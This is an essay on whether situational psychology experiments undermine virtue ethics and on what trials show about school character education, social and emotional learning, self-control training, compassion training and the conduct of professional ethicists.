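This explanation fits the seminarians best, but some of the hurried ones didn't notice the man by the road, so they can't have weighed his needs against their appointment. It doesn't fit the dime experiment at all, because failing to find a dime in a coin slot is not a reason to leave a stranger's papers on the ground. The Milgram participants who kept obeying while a man screamed weren't guided by good judgement, so it is hard to call their obedience a virtue.

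Kamtekar objects more broadly that Harman and Doris have the wrong idea of virtue because they leave out practical wisdom. A wise person might stand and fight one day and run away the next. If psychologists only count how often she fights, they will mistake good judgement for inconsistency.

Doris replies that admirable perception isn't enough, because we also care about what people do. He adds that perception may itself depend on the situation, as it seems to have done for the seminarians who noticed nothing. Kamtekar is right that a simple count of acts can mislead. But practical wisdom doesn't explain the results very well, because a practically wise person would usually act the same way in both conditions. For example, a woman under a bookcase needs your help at least as much when the person beside you is doing nothing.

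The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that fear of embarrassment explains much of this behaviour. Someone who rushes into the next room to help may find that nothing is wrong and feel foolish, and a participant who defies an experimenter has to make a scene. They say that people underestimate this fear. If they are right, the situations weren't as trivial to the people in them as they look to us. This suggests that training could work on the fear of embarrassment, though it doesn't show that the participants were compassionate.

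### If-then profiles

Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book helped start the argument about traits, later looked for consistency in how each person's behaviour changes between situations. He and Yuichi Shoda modelled personality as a person's beliefs, desires, goals and feelings, and how these affect one another. Different situations set off different parts of this system, which produces if-then patterns such as "if a classmate teases him, he shouts".

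Their evidence included observations of children at a summer treatment camp. The researchers recorded how aggressive each child was in situations such as when another child teased or approached him, or when an adult warned him. One child rarely became verbally aggressive when teased, while another did. Two children could therefore be equally aggressive on average but in different situations, and a single score for aggression would not show this difference.

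The model also distinguishes how a situation looks to an observer from what it means to the person in it. A bowling alley and an office have little in common, but a man who feels criticised in both may defend himself in the same way. The philosophers Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow use the model to defend virtue, suggesting that a virtue could be a lasting cluster of beliefs, desires and goals that produces different acts in different situations.

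The model makes such virtues possible, but it doesn't show that many people have them. The clusters could be narrow or bad. "If nobody else gets up, I stay in my chair" is a stable if-then pattern, and it describes most of the people in the bookcase experiment. Harman and Doris could accept nearly all of the model and still keep step 3. Alfano also doubts that research on troubled young people can support a theory of virtue. His doubt is a reason to make similar observations of ordinary adults, though it would be surprising if they had no such patterns. The psychologist John Johnson has complained that the model mostly gives new names to what everyone already knows about beliefs and desires.

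### Miller's mixed traits

The philosopher Christian Miller agrees with Harman and Doris that most people have neither virtues nor vices. But he thinks most people do have global traits, which he calls mixed because they lead to good behaviour in some conditions and bad behaviour in others. In a review of Miller's book *Character and Moral Psychology*, Doris and Spino give the example of someone who always helps when she is in a good mood and never when she is in a bad one. An observer who doesn't know her mood will think she is inconsistent. For Miller, she has the same trait, mood-dependent helpfulness, in every situation.

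Miller's theory fits the experiments well. A caller helps if finding a dime improves her mood, and fear of looking foolish in front of a stranger keeps her from helping.

Doris and Spino worry that Miller's theory could be made to fit almost any behaviour. Guilt, anger, embarrassment and many beliefs can all affect whether someone helps, and the same combination may never occur twice. If the woman in their example starts helping in a bad mood because she wants her new colleagues to like her, Miller can add this to her mixed trait. They also imagine a man, Greg, who has the strength to be honest only every other time. His behaviour follows a perfect pattern, but nobody would call him honest. Miller would agree that Greg lacks the virtue, so the example doesn't refute him. The first objection is more serious, although researchers could answer it by naming the influences in advance and testing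 predictions about them. They could predict, for instance, that if guilt makes a person helpful at work, it will also make her helpful at home. Alfano adds that Miller relies on many old studies with as few as 20 people in each group, which makes their results less trustworthy.

### If virtue is rare, what has training achieved?

The most common defence of virtue ethics accepts step 3 and rejects step 4. Plato and Aristotle thought that few people were virtuous, so they would not have expected most callers or seminarians to pass these tests. *The Empirical Argument Against Virtue* questions whether one standard should apply to everybody, since people's psychology and circumstances differ. But by the usual standard, the experiments give defenders of virtue no reason to think virtue is common.

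This defence protects the theory, but it raises the difficult question of what good training could achieve. The researchers measured people more or less as they found them, rather than giving some people moral training and comparing them with others who hadn't had it. Their results can show how people commonly behave, but they can't answer the question about training.

However, most of these adults had already had some moral training. Their parents had corrected them, their schools had expected them to behave, and many had presumably gone to church. If hardly any of them became virtuous, existing training has mostly failed to produce virtue. Protagoras would reply that we should compare them with people who had no moral upbringing, who might behave far worse. He could be right, since training can do a lot of good without making people virtuous, though that would be a more modest achievement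 than the one Aristotle described.

The seminarians are the closest these experiments come to a group with special moral training, and only one in ten of them helped when in a hurry. We can't tell whether their training had failed, because Darley and Batson didn't test similar students from outside the seminary, who might have helped even less often.

Doris thinks defending virtue ethics by saying that virtue is rare also takes away much of the theory's attraction. Aristotle wanted to help people become good, and modern Aristotelians often stress moral education. If they say that almost nobody succeeds, they need to explain how the few succeed and what the rest of us can hope for. Most of Milgram's participants failed to do what we would expect of any decent person, which is a lower standard than ideal virtue.

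Some virtue ethicists answer that virtue is a skill acquired through long and effortful practice, which would explain why it is rare but still possible. But research on expertise is not entirely encouraging. Experts usually need years of intensive training, and their ability is often narrow. People who know a lot about baseball, for example, remember facts about baseball unusually well, but not other facts. Talent mators as well as practice. Moral skill is also harder to measure than skill at chess, because people disagree about what counts as moral success. And moral mistakes are easier to miss than lost games. A seminarian who doesn't notice a man by the road may never learn that he made a mistake.

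If Sabini and Silver are right about embarrassment, a course that only taught people to value compassion would leave out much of what they need. The course might do better to have them practise being the first to get up, or refusing an order from someone in charge. Mencius tried something similar with the king who pitied an ox. Researchers could test such a course by assigning people to it at random and staging an unexpected emergency several months later.

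Doris thinks the people who told Milgram how far they would go trusted their own character too much, and that this kind of confidence often gets people into trouble. He imagines a woman whose colleague, after a long flirtation, invites her to dinner while her spouse is away. If she is sure of her own fidelity, she may go, but if she knows how easily situations change behaviour, she will stay at home. Moral training could therefore do harm if it made people more confident in their goodness without making them behave any better. Harman preferred to put less effort into building character and more into improving institutions.

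## Do school character programmes change what pupils do?

Trials of school programmes can show what moral training does because they compare pupils who took a course with pupils who didn't, whereas Milgram and the other experimenters compared people in different situations. Across hundreds of these trials, the trained pupils do slightly better on average. But a large trial funded by the American government found no difference between schools with a programme and schools without one.

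### The average of 214 studies

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger studies. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) covered 214 studies with a total of 307,512 participants. The average effect was *g* = 0.24, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, was 0.19 to 0.28.

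If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.24 means that the average trained pupil does better than about 59% of untrained pupils. A randomly chosen trained pupil would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57 times in 100. In the invented trial at Ruth's school, an effect of this size would mean that trained pupils changed about half an answer fewer per test than untrained pupils.

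A small average improvement can still matter for the worst-behaved pupils. Suppose 20 per cent of untrained pupils behave badly enough to worry the head teacher. If a programme improved every pupil's conduct by 0.24 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 14 per cent. This assumes that the 0.24 figure is accurate and that it measures conduct.

The figure is probably too high. Brown and colleagues found signs that the published studies were a biased selection, and when they corrected for this, the average fell but stayed above zero. Such a bias can be large. Suppose a programme with a true effect of 0.10 is tested in many small trials, each with 50 trained and 50 untrained pupils. Only about 7 in 100 of these trials would find a statistically significant benefit, and the average effect in those trials would be about 0.48. If journals published only the significant results, readers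 would think the programme was nearly five times as effective as it was.

Selection can also happen within a study, when researchers measure many outcomes and report only those that improved. An earlier meta-analysis of 64 studies gave a higher average effect, 0.33, but it used 836 comparisons, or about 13 per study, which leaves room for this kind of selection. The analysts found signs of biased reporting in some of the studies. The two meta-analyses probably share many older studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

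### Seven programmes in 84 schools

From autumn 2004 to spring 2007, the US Department of Education's research arm tested seven schoolwide programmes in one trial. *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010) reports that a research company randomly assigned 84 schools in six states either to use one of the programmes or to continue as before. The company followed more than 6,000 children from the start of third grade, when they were about eight, to the end of fifth grade.

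The programmes differed a good deal. In Love in a Big World, teachers led 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and self-control, along with assemblies and service projects. Second Step and Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies (PATHS) focused more on handling feelings and conflicts. Each year the researchers measured 20 outcomes covering the children's social and emotional competence, behaviour and schoolwork, and how they and others saw the school.

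With so many outcomes, some differences will look significant by luck. At the usual standard, that happens in about one comparison in twenty even when a programme does nothing. Ruby and Doolittle (2010), in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development*, therefore compared the number of significant results with the number that chance would produce:

| Analysis | Comparisons | Significant results expected by chance | Significant results found |
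|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes together, year by year | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Each programme, year by year | 420 | 21 | 16 (9 good, 7 bad) |
| Each programme, growth over the three years | 126 | 6 | 6 (2 good, 4 bad) |
| By gender, year by year | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| By initial level of risk, year by year | 270 | 14 | 41 |

The results in the first three rows are almost exactly what we would expect if the programmes had no effect. The last two rows contain more statistically significant results than chance would explain, so the programmes may have affected some groups of children differently from others. But the counts don't show whether those effects were good or bad, and Ruby and Doolittle did not conclude that the programmes improved outcomes for any group.

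Evaluating a character programme after only one year can be misleading, as Love in a Big World shows. After the first year, pupils in the programme were more altruistic and more supportive of their teachers than pupils in the comparison schools. By the third year both advantages had gone, and the programme's pupils were now less engaged with learning and felt less safe at school.

### Why did the trial find nothing?

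One possible reason is that the comparison schools were also teaching character. Between 20 and 36 per cent of their teachers reported using activities aimed at a character education goal, compared with 68 to 72 per cent in the programme schools. Massetti, an investigator at the Buffalo site, says in the New York State School Boards Association's *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010) that schools in the city used common strategies whether or not they took part in the study.

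Suppose such activities improve a class by 0.24, whoever designed them. The share of teachers using them was about 42 percentage points higher in programme schools, so the expected difference between the two groups of schools is 0.24 × 0.42, or about 0.10. Even a trial with 84 schools could easily miss an effect of that size on any single outcome. However, a small real benefit should have tilted the significant results towards favourable ones. For individual programmes, nine were favourable and seven unfavourable in one analysis, and two were favourable and four unfavourable in the other.

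The trial shows whether an ordinary American primary school in those years gained anything by adopting one of these seven programmes, which is what a head teacher with a limited budget needs to know. It doesn't show how children would behave if nobody at school taught them to be good.

Poor delivery does not seem to explain the results, since schools that followed their programme more closely did no better. This is somewhat surprising even if the programmes were useless, because a school that can organise three years of lessons properly is probably well run in other ways. But the programmes also failed to change some of what teachers did outside the set activities, such as modelling polite behaviour or involving pupils in decisions. If character depends mainly on how adults treat children throughout the day, as Aristotle's emphasis on practice under guidance suggests, the programmes may have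 changed too little of that treatment.

Some advocates said the trial was too short. Joseph Mazzola, who directed a national character education organisation, told Sparks that lasting results would take "three years or more". He may be right, but this trial lasted three years, longer than most schools would wait, and nothing in the results suggests the benefits were growing.

Mark Greenberg, who studied PATHS, thought that some children had benefited but the average didn't show it. He argued that if 80 per cent of pupils have no behaviour problems to begin with, a programme for everyone has little to improve. This is statistically reasonable, because if only one child in five could benefit, and each of those improved by half a standard deviation, the average effect would again be just 0.10. Ruby replied that the local research teams had agreed in advance to study all the children because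 they expected the programmes to help everybody, and that a programme only for troubled children would be a different kind of intervention. This is a fair defence of the trial, since the programmes were promoted as improving whole schools, but Greenberg could still be right about which children benefit.

Differences in outcome measures may explain part of the gap between this trial and the meta-analyses. The federal researchers used the same 20 measures for all seven programmes. Researchers who study a single programme often design a test around what it teaches, and pupils usually do better on material they have been taught.

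### Positive Action's conflicting results

One of the seven programmes, Positive Action, has also produced some of the best results in the field. Carol Allred, a teacher and school administrator, began developing it in 1977. According to *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects*, pupils have 15-minute lessons up to four days a week, and the head teacher organises activities to improve the school's atmosphere. Parents can teach matching lessons at home. The central idea is that children feel good about themselves when they do good things, and that noticing this feeling will lead them to do more. This is close to Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, in which a child comes to value sharing by enjoying it.

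*Use of a social and character development program to prevent substance use* (Beets, Flay and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial in 20 Hawaiian schools, which were matched in pairs, with ten assigned to the programme and ten to a comparison group. After up to five years, 1,714 fifth-graders reported on their own substance use, violence and sexual activity. The researchers concluded that the programme had substantially reduced these behaviours. Researchers also reported good results from a second trial, in 14 Chicago schools.

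In *The World Health Organization's Health Promoting Schools framework*, a systematic review of school health programmes, the two Positive Action trials show strikingly large effects on violent behaviour, with odds ratios of 0.32 and 0.38. These are the odds of violence among trained pupils divided by the odds among untrained pupils, where the odds are the number who were violent divided by the number who weren't. If 20 in 100 untrained pupils reported violence, an odds ratio of 0.38 would mean that only about 9 in 100 trained pupils did. By the usual conversion, an odds ratio of 0.38 equals a *g* of about 0.5, twice the average that Brown and colleagues found. A much larger study in the same review, of another programme that also targeted several kinds of risky behaviour, found no effect on violence.

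The Chicago trial is especially puzzling because its schools were also the Illinois site of the federal trial, where Brian Flay led the research team. The federal researchers found no evidence that Positive Action improved behaviour by the end of fifth grade. *Effects of the Positive Action programme on problem behaviours* (2011) reports a different result for roughly 510 fifth-graders from the same 14 schools, who described their own substance use, serious violence, bullying and disruptive behaviour. Both analyses cover the same lessons, so the disagreement has to come from what the researchers measured and how they analysed it, rather than from better teaching of the programme.

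Both trials also relied heavily on children's reports of their own bad behaviour, and pupils who had spent years hearing that good actions make people feel good knew which answers were expected of them. According to Blueprints, a registry of programmes for young people, the researchers in the Chicago trial followed the children until eighth grade but dropped those who changed schools and added new arrivals. The final groups therefore differed somewhat from those the lottery had created.

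Flay is married to Allred. A notice in *Impact of the Positive Action program*, which examines achievement, absences and discipline in the Hawaiian schools, says that his spouse has a significant financial interest in the company that sells the programme. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers deserve credit for disclosing it. *Integration of academic and health education for the prevention of physical aggression*, a review that found Positive Action's results consistently good in both places, suggests that a developer's involvement might matter for a less worrying reason, because developers tend to make sure schools teach the programme properly. It also points out that Positive Action works on the classroom and the whole school for several years, which many programmes don't.

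Still, a researcher with a stake in a programme can make every decision about outcomes, age groups and statistical models in good faith and end up with a flattering result. The federal trial left less room for this, because the research teams had agreed on the design beforehand and two independent panels had reviewed the analyses. Its result therefore deserves more weight than the Chicago team's own analysis, though a new trial of Positive Action by people with no connection to it would be better than either. Some reviewers now check for this problem routinely. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, for instance, lists whether each study's evaluator was independent of the developer.

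### Skills, attitudes and behaviour

Many programmes once called character education are now called social and emotional learning (SEL). They teach pupils to recognise and manage feelings, get on with others and think before acting. The new label puts less emphasis on virtue, but the lessons overlap with those of character education, and two of the seven federal programmes, PATHS and Second Step, are commonly classed as SEL.

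The general verdict on SEL is favourable. The Learning Policy Institute's *Evidence for Social and Emotional Learning in Schools* summarises 12 meta-analyses and finds consistent benefits for pupils' skills, behaviour and schoolwork. The benefits are small, however, and they vary with the outcome. EdCentral describes a meta-analysis by Shi and Cheung of 59 studies, covering 12 programmes, that separated the outcomes:

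| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | Percentile of the average trained pupil among untrained pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills | 0.17 | 57th |
| Feelings and attitudes | 0.09 | 54th |
| Good and bad behaviour | 0.14 | 56th |
| Schoolwork | 0.13 | 55th |

Randomised trials showed smaller effects than other studies, as we would expect if keen schools volunteer for a programme and would have improved somewhat without it.

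The low figure for attitudes is disappointing for anyone interested in virtue, because Aristotle's learner is supposed to end up wanting different things. Pupils in these studies changed more in what they could do than in how they felt about it. But attitude questionnaires may just be insensitive, and the differences between the four figures are too small to support a theory. *Teaching happiness to students* summarises follow-ups at least six months later, which show the same order, with 0.23 for skills and 0.13 for attitudes.

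A 2023 meta-analysis found that SEL programmes had their largest effect on pupils' sense of safety and inclusion at school (Medical Xpress, 2023), which is not a character trait. Feeling safe and included is good in itself, and the improvement could come from better behaviour among pupils. But it could also come from friendlier teachers, in which case it might disappear when a child moved to another school. Hartshorne and May suspected something similar of the honest classes they found.

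Researchers are especially interested in prosocial behaviour, which the meta-analysis *Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students’ Prosocial Behavior* (2026) defines as voluntary behaviour intended to benefit others. But an outsider can't easily see what a child intends, and much of the evidence on behaviour comes from forms that pupils or teachers fill in. A teacher who has taught the lessons all year may start to notice kind acts she used to overlook, which would raise her ratings even if the children behaved as before.

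*A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship Between Character Education and Student Achievement* reports more positive results. Across 52 studies, it links character education to more love, integrity, compassion and self-discipline. This doesn't establish that the lessons were responsible, because schools that take character seriously may also have committed staff and supportive parents.

In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave children a chance to cheat or steal when the children thought nobody could find out. None of the trials in this section did this, so they offer almost no evidence on the pressure test. A programme could reduce fights in a playground supervised by adults without making any child less likely to cheat when left alone with an answer key.

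### Learning about virtue in Narnia

An English programme called Narnian Virtues shows most clearly the difference between knowing about virtue and practising it. It used C. S. Lewis's novel *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* to teach 11- and 12-year-olds about wisdom, love, integrity, fortitude, self-control and justice. The programme took up two of the five weekly English lessons for twelve weeks. Pupils read a page or so, such as the scene in which Edmund can't resist the witch's Turkish delight. They marked the virtues in green and the vices in red, then wrote about a time when they had shown the virtue or failed to. They also chose two virtues to practise. Pupils did more than recite a code, and the method resembles the schooling that Protagoras described, in which children learn from stories about good people.

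Pike, Hart and colleagues (2020), in *Character development through the curriculum*, compared 822 pupils in nine schools that used the programme with 404 pupils in eight schools that didn't. They matched the schools on size, type and the share of pupils eligible for free meals, but didn't assign them at random, and four of the nine programme schools already had a connection with the team. The table gives some of the average scores before and after.

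| Measure (highest possible score) | Programme pupils | Comparison pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples of the virtues (24) | 11.23 → 12.85 | 11.35 → 11.40 |
| Written test of virtue terms (21) | 1.91 → 6.55 | 1.32 → 2.34 |
| Acting on the virtues, self-rated (4) | 2.95 → 2.91 | 3.02 → 2.95 |
| Classroom behaviour, self-rated (4) | 2.67 → 2.51 | 2.76 → 2.51 |

The programme pupils clearly learned something. Their average on the written test, which only 217 pupils took, more than tripled, although it was still below a third of the marks. The recognition scores are less impressive than they seem, because pupils had to pick the two correct examples out of four for each virtue. If each virtue carried four marks, random guessing would average about 12.

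Reported conduct did not improve in the programme schools. Pike and colleagues note that self-ratings fell less there than in the comparison schools, and suggest that the lessons may have reduced a decline that comes with starting secondary school. The table gives little support for this. Both groups finished with the same score for classroom behaviour, and the comparison pupils' score fell further only because it had started higher.

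These figures also help to explain how a meta-analysis can report a respectable average effect when conduct hardly changes. In standard deviations of the initial scores, the programme's advantage was about 0.6 on the recognition test and about 0.05 on acting on the virtues. These average roughly 0.3, which is close to the average effects for character education as a whole but describes neither result well.

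If a term spent studying integrity raised the pupils' standards, they may have rated themselves more harshly, and this reference bias may hide a real improvement. The researchers chose not to ask teachers or parents, reasoning that an outsider sees behaviour but not the motive behind it. That is a good Aristotelian reason not to rely on outsiders alone. But with no outside reports, and no improvement in the pupils' own, the study has no evidence that the programme changed what they did.

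Pike and colleagues suggest that knowledge comes first and behaviour follows later. Francis, Pike and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the pilot Narnian Virtues Character Education English Curriculum Project*, had already found the same pattern in 86 pupils who took a six-week version: knowledge rose, none of the twelve self-rated virtues did, and gratitude fell slightly. They had sensibly predicted that behaviour wouldn't change in so short a time, but this meant that no disappointing result could have counted against the programme. To test for a delay, researchers would have to say how long it should last and then measure conduct at the end of it. Hartshorne and May's results make it seem optimistic to expect behaviour to follow even after a long delay, because the children in their study who knew more about right and wrong cheated only slightly less.

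The programme's designers, like those of Positive Action, evaluated their own programme. They did so with £1.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation, according to the University of Leeds' *About the Project*. They nevertheless reported that the main result they had hoped for did not occur. Thomas Lickona, one of the designers, told Christianity Today (2020) that the changes were statistically significant but not necessarily "educationally significant".

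### Do some methods work better than others?

Brown and colleagues found that three programmes had above-average effects in more than one assessment: Kohlberg's dilemma discussion; cognitive problem-solving, which teaches children to think of several ways out of a conflict and what each would lead to; and Strong Kids, a short course on understanding and managing feelings. Mentoring programmes and single-session programmes also had above-average effects.

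We should be cautious about the result for single sessions, because if character comes from repeated practice, one lesson ought to do less than thirty. There were only a few such studies, and a test given soon after a single lesson is likely to reflect what pupils have just heard and their wish to please a visitor. Short studies are also cheap to run, which makes it easier to leave a failed one unpublished.

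Dilemma discussion has a similar problem. Researchers have often judged it by moral reasoning, as in the studies that ASCD reviewed, and moral reasoning is what pupils practise in the discussions. A programme that aims to reduce fighting has a harder job, because its pupils have to apply what they learned in a real quarrel outside the lesson. The effect sizes of the two kinds of programme are therefore not directly comparable.

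Mentoring is more promising in principle, since it gives a child a lasting relationship with someone who can notice her particular faults. Aristotle similarly thought a father could fit training to his child better than a city could. Pike and colleagues also concluded that their course was too uniform, because pupils spent most of their time on virtues they hadn't chosen, and recommended adding individual coaching. But mentors often work with children who are already in difficulty and have more room to improve, so a larger effect from mentoring doesn't prove that it would do more for a whole class.

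*What we Know, and What we Need to Find out*, a review of SEL on the website of an organisation that promotes it, finds consistent benefits but "little consistency" about the conditions in which programmes work best. To find out which method is best, researchers would need to randomly assign similar schools to different methods and measure the same conduct in all of them. The federal trial did use the same 20 measures for seven programmes, though at different sites, and none stood out.

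## Does moral training carry over to settings it did not cover?

Nineteenth-century teachers often defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind. They thought studying Latin would strengthen pupils' memory and reasoning for everything else, even though few would ever need the language itself. This theory, called the doctrine of formal discipline, also had a moral version. A boy who learned to finish dull exercises and admit his mistakes in class would supposedly become a diligent and honest man.

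### Identical elements

In *The influence of improvement in one mental function* (1901), Woodworth and Thorndike tested the doctrine on six people. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they were much more accurate. They usually improved less at guessing the areas of other shapes, and some didn't improve at all.

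Skill did not carry over uniformly even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one such gap could be luck, but there were too many for luck to explain them all. In a companion article with the same title, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on marking other kinds of words.

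They concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements, and they called the mind "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". For example, someone who has practised judging the size of rectangles can judge a triangle better if she thinks "that is about as big as a rectangle of 49", because the rectangle is then an element of both tasks. They named morality as one of the abilities their question covered but never tested it.

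The theory predicts that practice in marking her own spelling honestly will help Ruth be honest when she marks her arithmetic tests, where she also has an answer key and the same chance to cheat. The practice should help much less when she finds a classmate's purse.

An idea can also be a shared element, however, so the theory allows for more carry-over than it seems to. In 1908 the American psychologist Charles Judd had two groups of boys throw darts at a target under water, after teaching one group how water bends light. The groups did about equally well with the target twelve inches down. When Judd moved it to four inches, the boys who understood refraction adjusted much better. If Ruth understands why cheating is unfair, she might likewise recognise unfairness in situations she has never practised. But the boys already wanted to hit the target, whereas a child can see that something is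 unfair and still want to do it.

Counting ideas as elements also makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any two situations share some idea. The theory makes a definite prediction only if someone lists the shared elements before the test.

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to a task much like the one people practised, from far transfer, to a different kind of task. Cognitive training, such as memory exercises, does produce near transfer. But according to *Cognitive Training*, the overall far-transfer effect is zero, and the type of training makes little or no difference.

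### Can people exercise self-control like a muscle?

Moral training might carry over better if many kinds of good conduct depend on one general capacity. Self-control is an obvious candidate, because Daniel needs it both to ignore Ruth's answers and to keep his temper. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use but grows stronger with exercise. If they are right, practising self-control on trivial tasks should also help people use it when it matters.

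Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Does Self-Control Training Improve Self-Control?*, combined 33 randomised studies of such training, with 2,616 adults. Most participants were students, and they usually trained for two weeks. For example, they brushed their teeth with their non-dominant hand, avoided slang or squeezed a handgrip. The researchers then measured something participants had not practised, such as aggression or success in giving up smoking. The average effect was *g* = 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.42.

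This was already much lower than the average effect of 1.07 reported in a 2010 meta-analysis of nine studies. One of those studies had an effect above 8, which would mean almost no overlap between trained and untrained people. That is hard to believe of any psychological treatment.

The newer average is probably still too high, because it depends on who did the studies and how:

| Studies compared | Average effect (*g*) |
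|---|---|
| Published | 0.37 |
| Unpublished | 0.13 |
| By Baumeister or his known collaborators | 0.51 |
| By other researchers | 0.22 |
| Control group did nothing | 0.43 |
| Control group did some other task | 0.23 |

Only the difference between research groups was statistically significant, but all three differences are in the direction we would expect if bias had raised the average. An active control group, which is given its own task, matters because people who have spent two weeks brushing their teeth with their non-dominant hand expect something to have changed. Two methods of correcting for missing studies gave estimates of 0.24 and 0.13, and the lower one is not clearly different from zero.

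Miles, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?*, ran a more careful trial with 174 students. Some practised self-control for six weeks, through either everyday behaviour or mental tasks, while others did unrelated tasks or had no contact with the researchers. The trained students kept to their programme but did no better on any measure of self-control, in the laboratory or in everyday life. A trial of this size would very probably detect an effect of 0.5, but it would have only about one chance in four of detecting an effect of 0.2 on any single measure, so a small benefit remains possible.

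The results for aggression matter most for moral training, and they follow the same pattern. *A self-control training app to increase self-control and reduce aggression* describes two small early experiments with promising results, one of which compared students who trained with students who did nothing (40 in total). *Twelve weeks of self-control training does not reduce aggression* (2023) reports a later trial with an active control group, in which neither four nor twelve weeks of practice made people less aggressive.

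More self-control might not make people kinder. The psychologist David Chester reviewed research that links aggression to both increased and decreased activity in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in self-control. He argues that self-control can help people carry out aggression as well as restrain it, according to VCU News' *New study from VCU finds aggression can arise from successful self-control* (2023). For example, someone planning revenge may need self-control to wait for the right moment.

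Teaching children strategies for self-control looks more promising than making them repeat exercises. Preschoolers can learn to find a treat less tempting by thinking about its shape instead of its taste. Friese and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programmes that teach such skills to children and adolescents, in which self-control improved by 0.32 and delinquency fell by 0.27. These averages may suffer from some of the same biases, but delinquency is much closer to what people mean by bad character than a poor result on a handgrip test.

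### Does compassion training make people more generous?

Self-control training could at best produce continence, since it leaves people's desires as they were. Compassion training tries to change what people feel and want. In a typical exercise, people sit quietly and wish a loved one well, then extend that wish to strangers. Mencius similarly wanted the king to extend his pity for the ox to his people.

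The largest study is the ReSource Project in Germany, which involved 332 adults. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*. Most of the trained participants took three courses of three months each, with weekly classes and about half an hour of daily practice. One course trained attention to the present moment, one trained compassion and gratitude, and one trained people to understand others' thoughts. Another group took only the compassion course, and 90 people had no training.

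The researchers tested generosity before the training and after each course. Participants divided real money with a stranger, decided how much of 50 euros to give to charity, and played a computer game in which they could help another player but would be worse off for it. The researchers combined these results with participants' answers about hypothetical choices to produce a single altruism score.

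Only the compassion course raised this score significantly. The gain was 0.20 standard deviations compared with no change, and 0.30 compared with the untrained group. The effect is small, but people who had practised compassion in a class gave away more money in tests that looked nothing like the class. However, one of the three trained groups showed no significant rise in altruism over its nine months. The untrained group also spent no comparable time with teachers, so we can't be sure how much of the gain came from compassion practice itself.

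After all three courses, participants rated themselves as more helpful and caring, but the changes in their self-ratings were almost unrelated to the changes in their generosity (correlation −0.02). If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they would have concluded that all three courses worked.

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 participants. They graded 61 per cent of the studies as weak, a third as moderate and none as strong. In the 16 studies with usable figures, meditation increased compassion and empathy but had no statistically significant effect on aggression or prejudice. Some of these studies measured self-compassion, or kindness to oneself, so the favourable results don't all concern kindness to others.

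Kreplin and colleagues also say, misleadingly, that compassion rose only in studies whose control group did nothing. The correlation between meditation and compassion was 0.36 in those studies and 0.37 in studies with active controls, but the second estimate was so uncertain that the true value could have been zero. The evidence from studies with active controls is therefore thin, but it doesn't show that the benefit disappears.

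*Mindfulness and Compassion* (Lim, Condon and DeSteno, 2015) reports one of the best tests of conduct. Participants used a phone app for three weeks to learn either meditation or mental skills such as problem-solving. Each participant then came to a laboratory, supposedly for tests of mental ability, and took the last free chair in the waiting room. A woman came in on crutches, wearing a large walking boot and visibly in pain, while two people working with the researchers stayed seated. About 37 per cent of those who had meditated gave her their chair, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

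This experiment had an active control group and measured whether people helped when they didn't know anyone was recording it. It even used passive bystanders, whose presence had kept most people in their seats in Latané and Rodin's experiment. But only 56 people took part, and if one or two of them had acted differently, the result would not have been statistically significant. The test also came right after the course.

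*Spreading positive change*, a favourable review of meditation research, says that people can become more helpful after a single session of a few minutes. Advocates present this as good news because short courses are easier to offer. The finding could also mean that some of these studies measure a passing mood, like that of a caller who has just found a dime, rather than a new disposition.

### Do people who study ethics behave better?

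If moral knowledge carried over to conduct, we might expect professional ethicists to behave unusually well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has tested this in several ways. In 2009 he reported that recent ethics books borrowed mainly by philosophers were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

In 2014 he and Joshua Rust published a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects in the United States. They asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and compared some of the answers with what people had done. To test the answers about email, for instance, they sent messages that seemed to come from students. The ethicists did not behave clearly better on any of the issues. Their answers about meat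 show how far opinion and conduct can come apart:

| Group | Thought regularly eating mammals was morally bad | Ate mammal meat at last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

A 2019 study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries mostly agreed, but there the ethicists did report eating less meat.

Ethicists were not randomly assigned to study ethics, so they might have behaved worse without it. Academic ethics is also mostly about whether arguments are sound, and few ethicists enter the field to improve themselves. Schwitzgebel suggests that people mainly aim to be about as good as those around them. If so, a philosopher who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may still eat it as long as her colleagues do.

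In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi published a more encouraging review of research on moral reasoning and action. Most of the roughly 75 studies found that people who reasoned at a higher level, usually measured by Kohlberg's stages, behaved better in some way. The evidence was strongest for delinquency and weaker for honesty and helping. Delinquents tended to reason at lower stages than other young people. Blasi found little support for the idea that people at the highest stages are better at resisting social pressure when they act.

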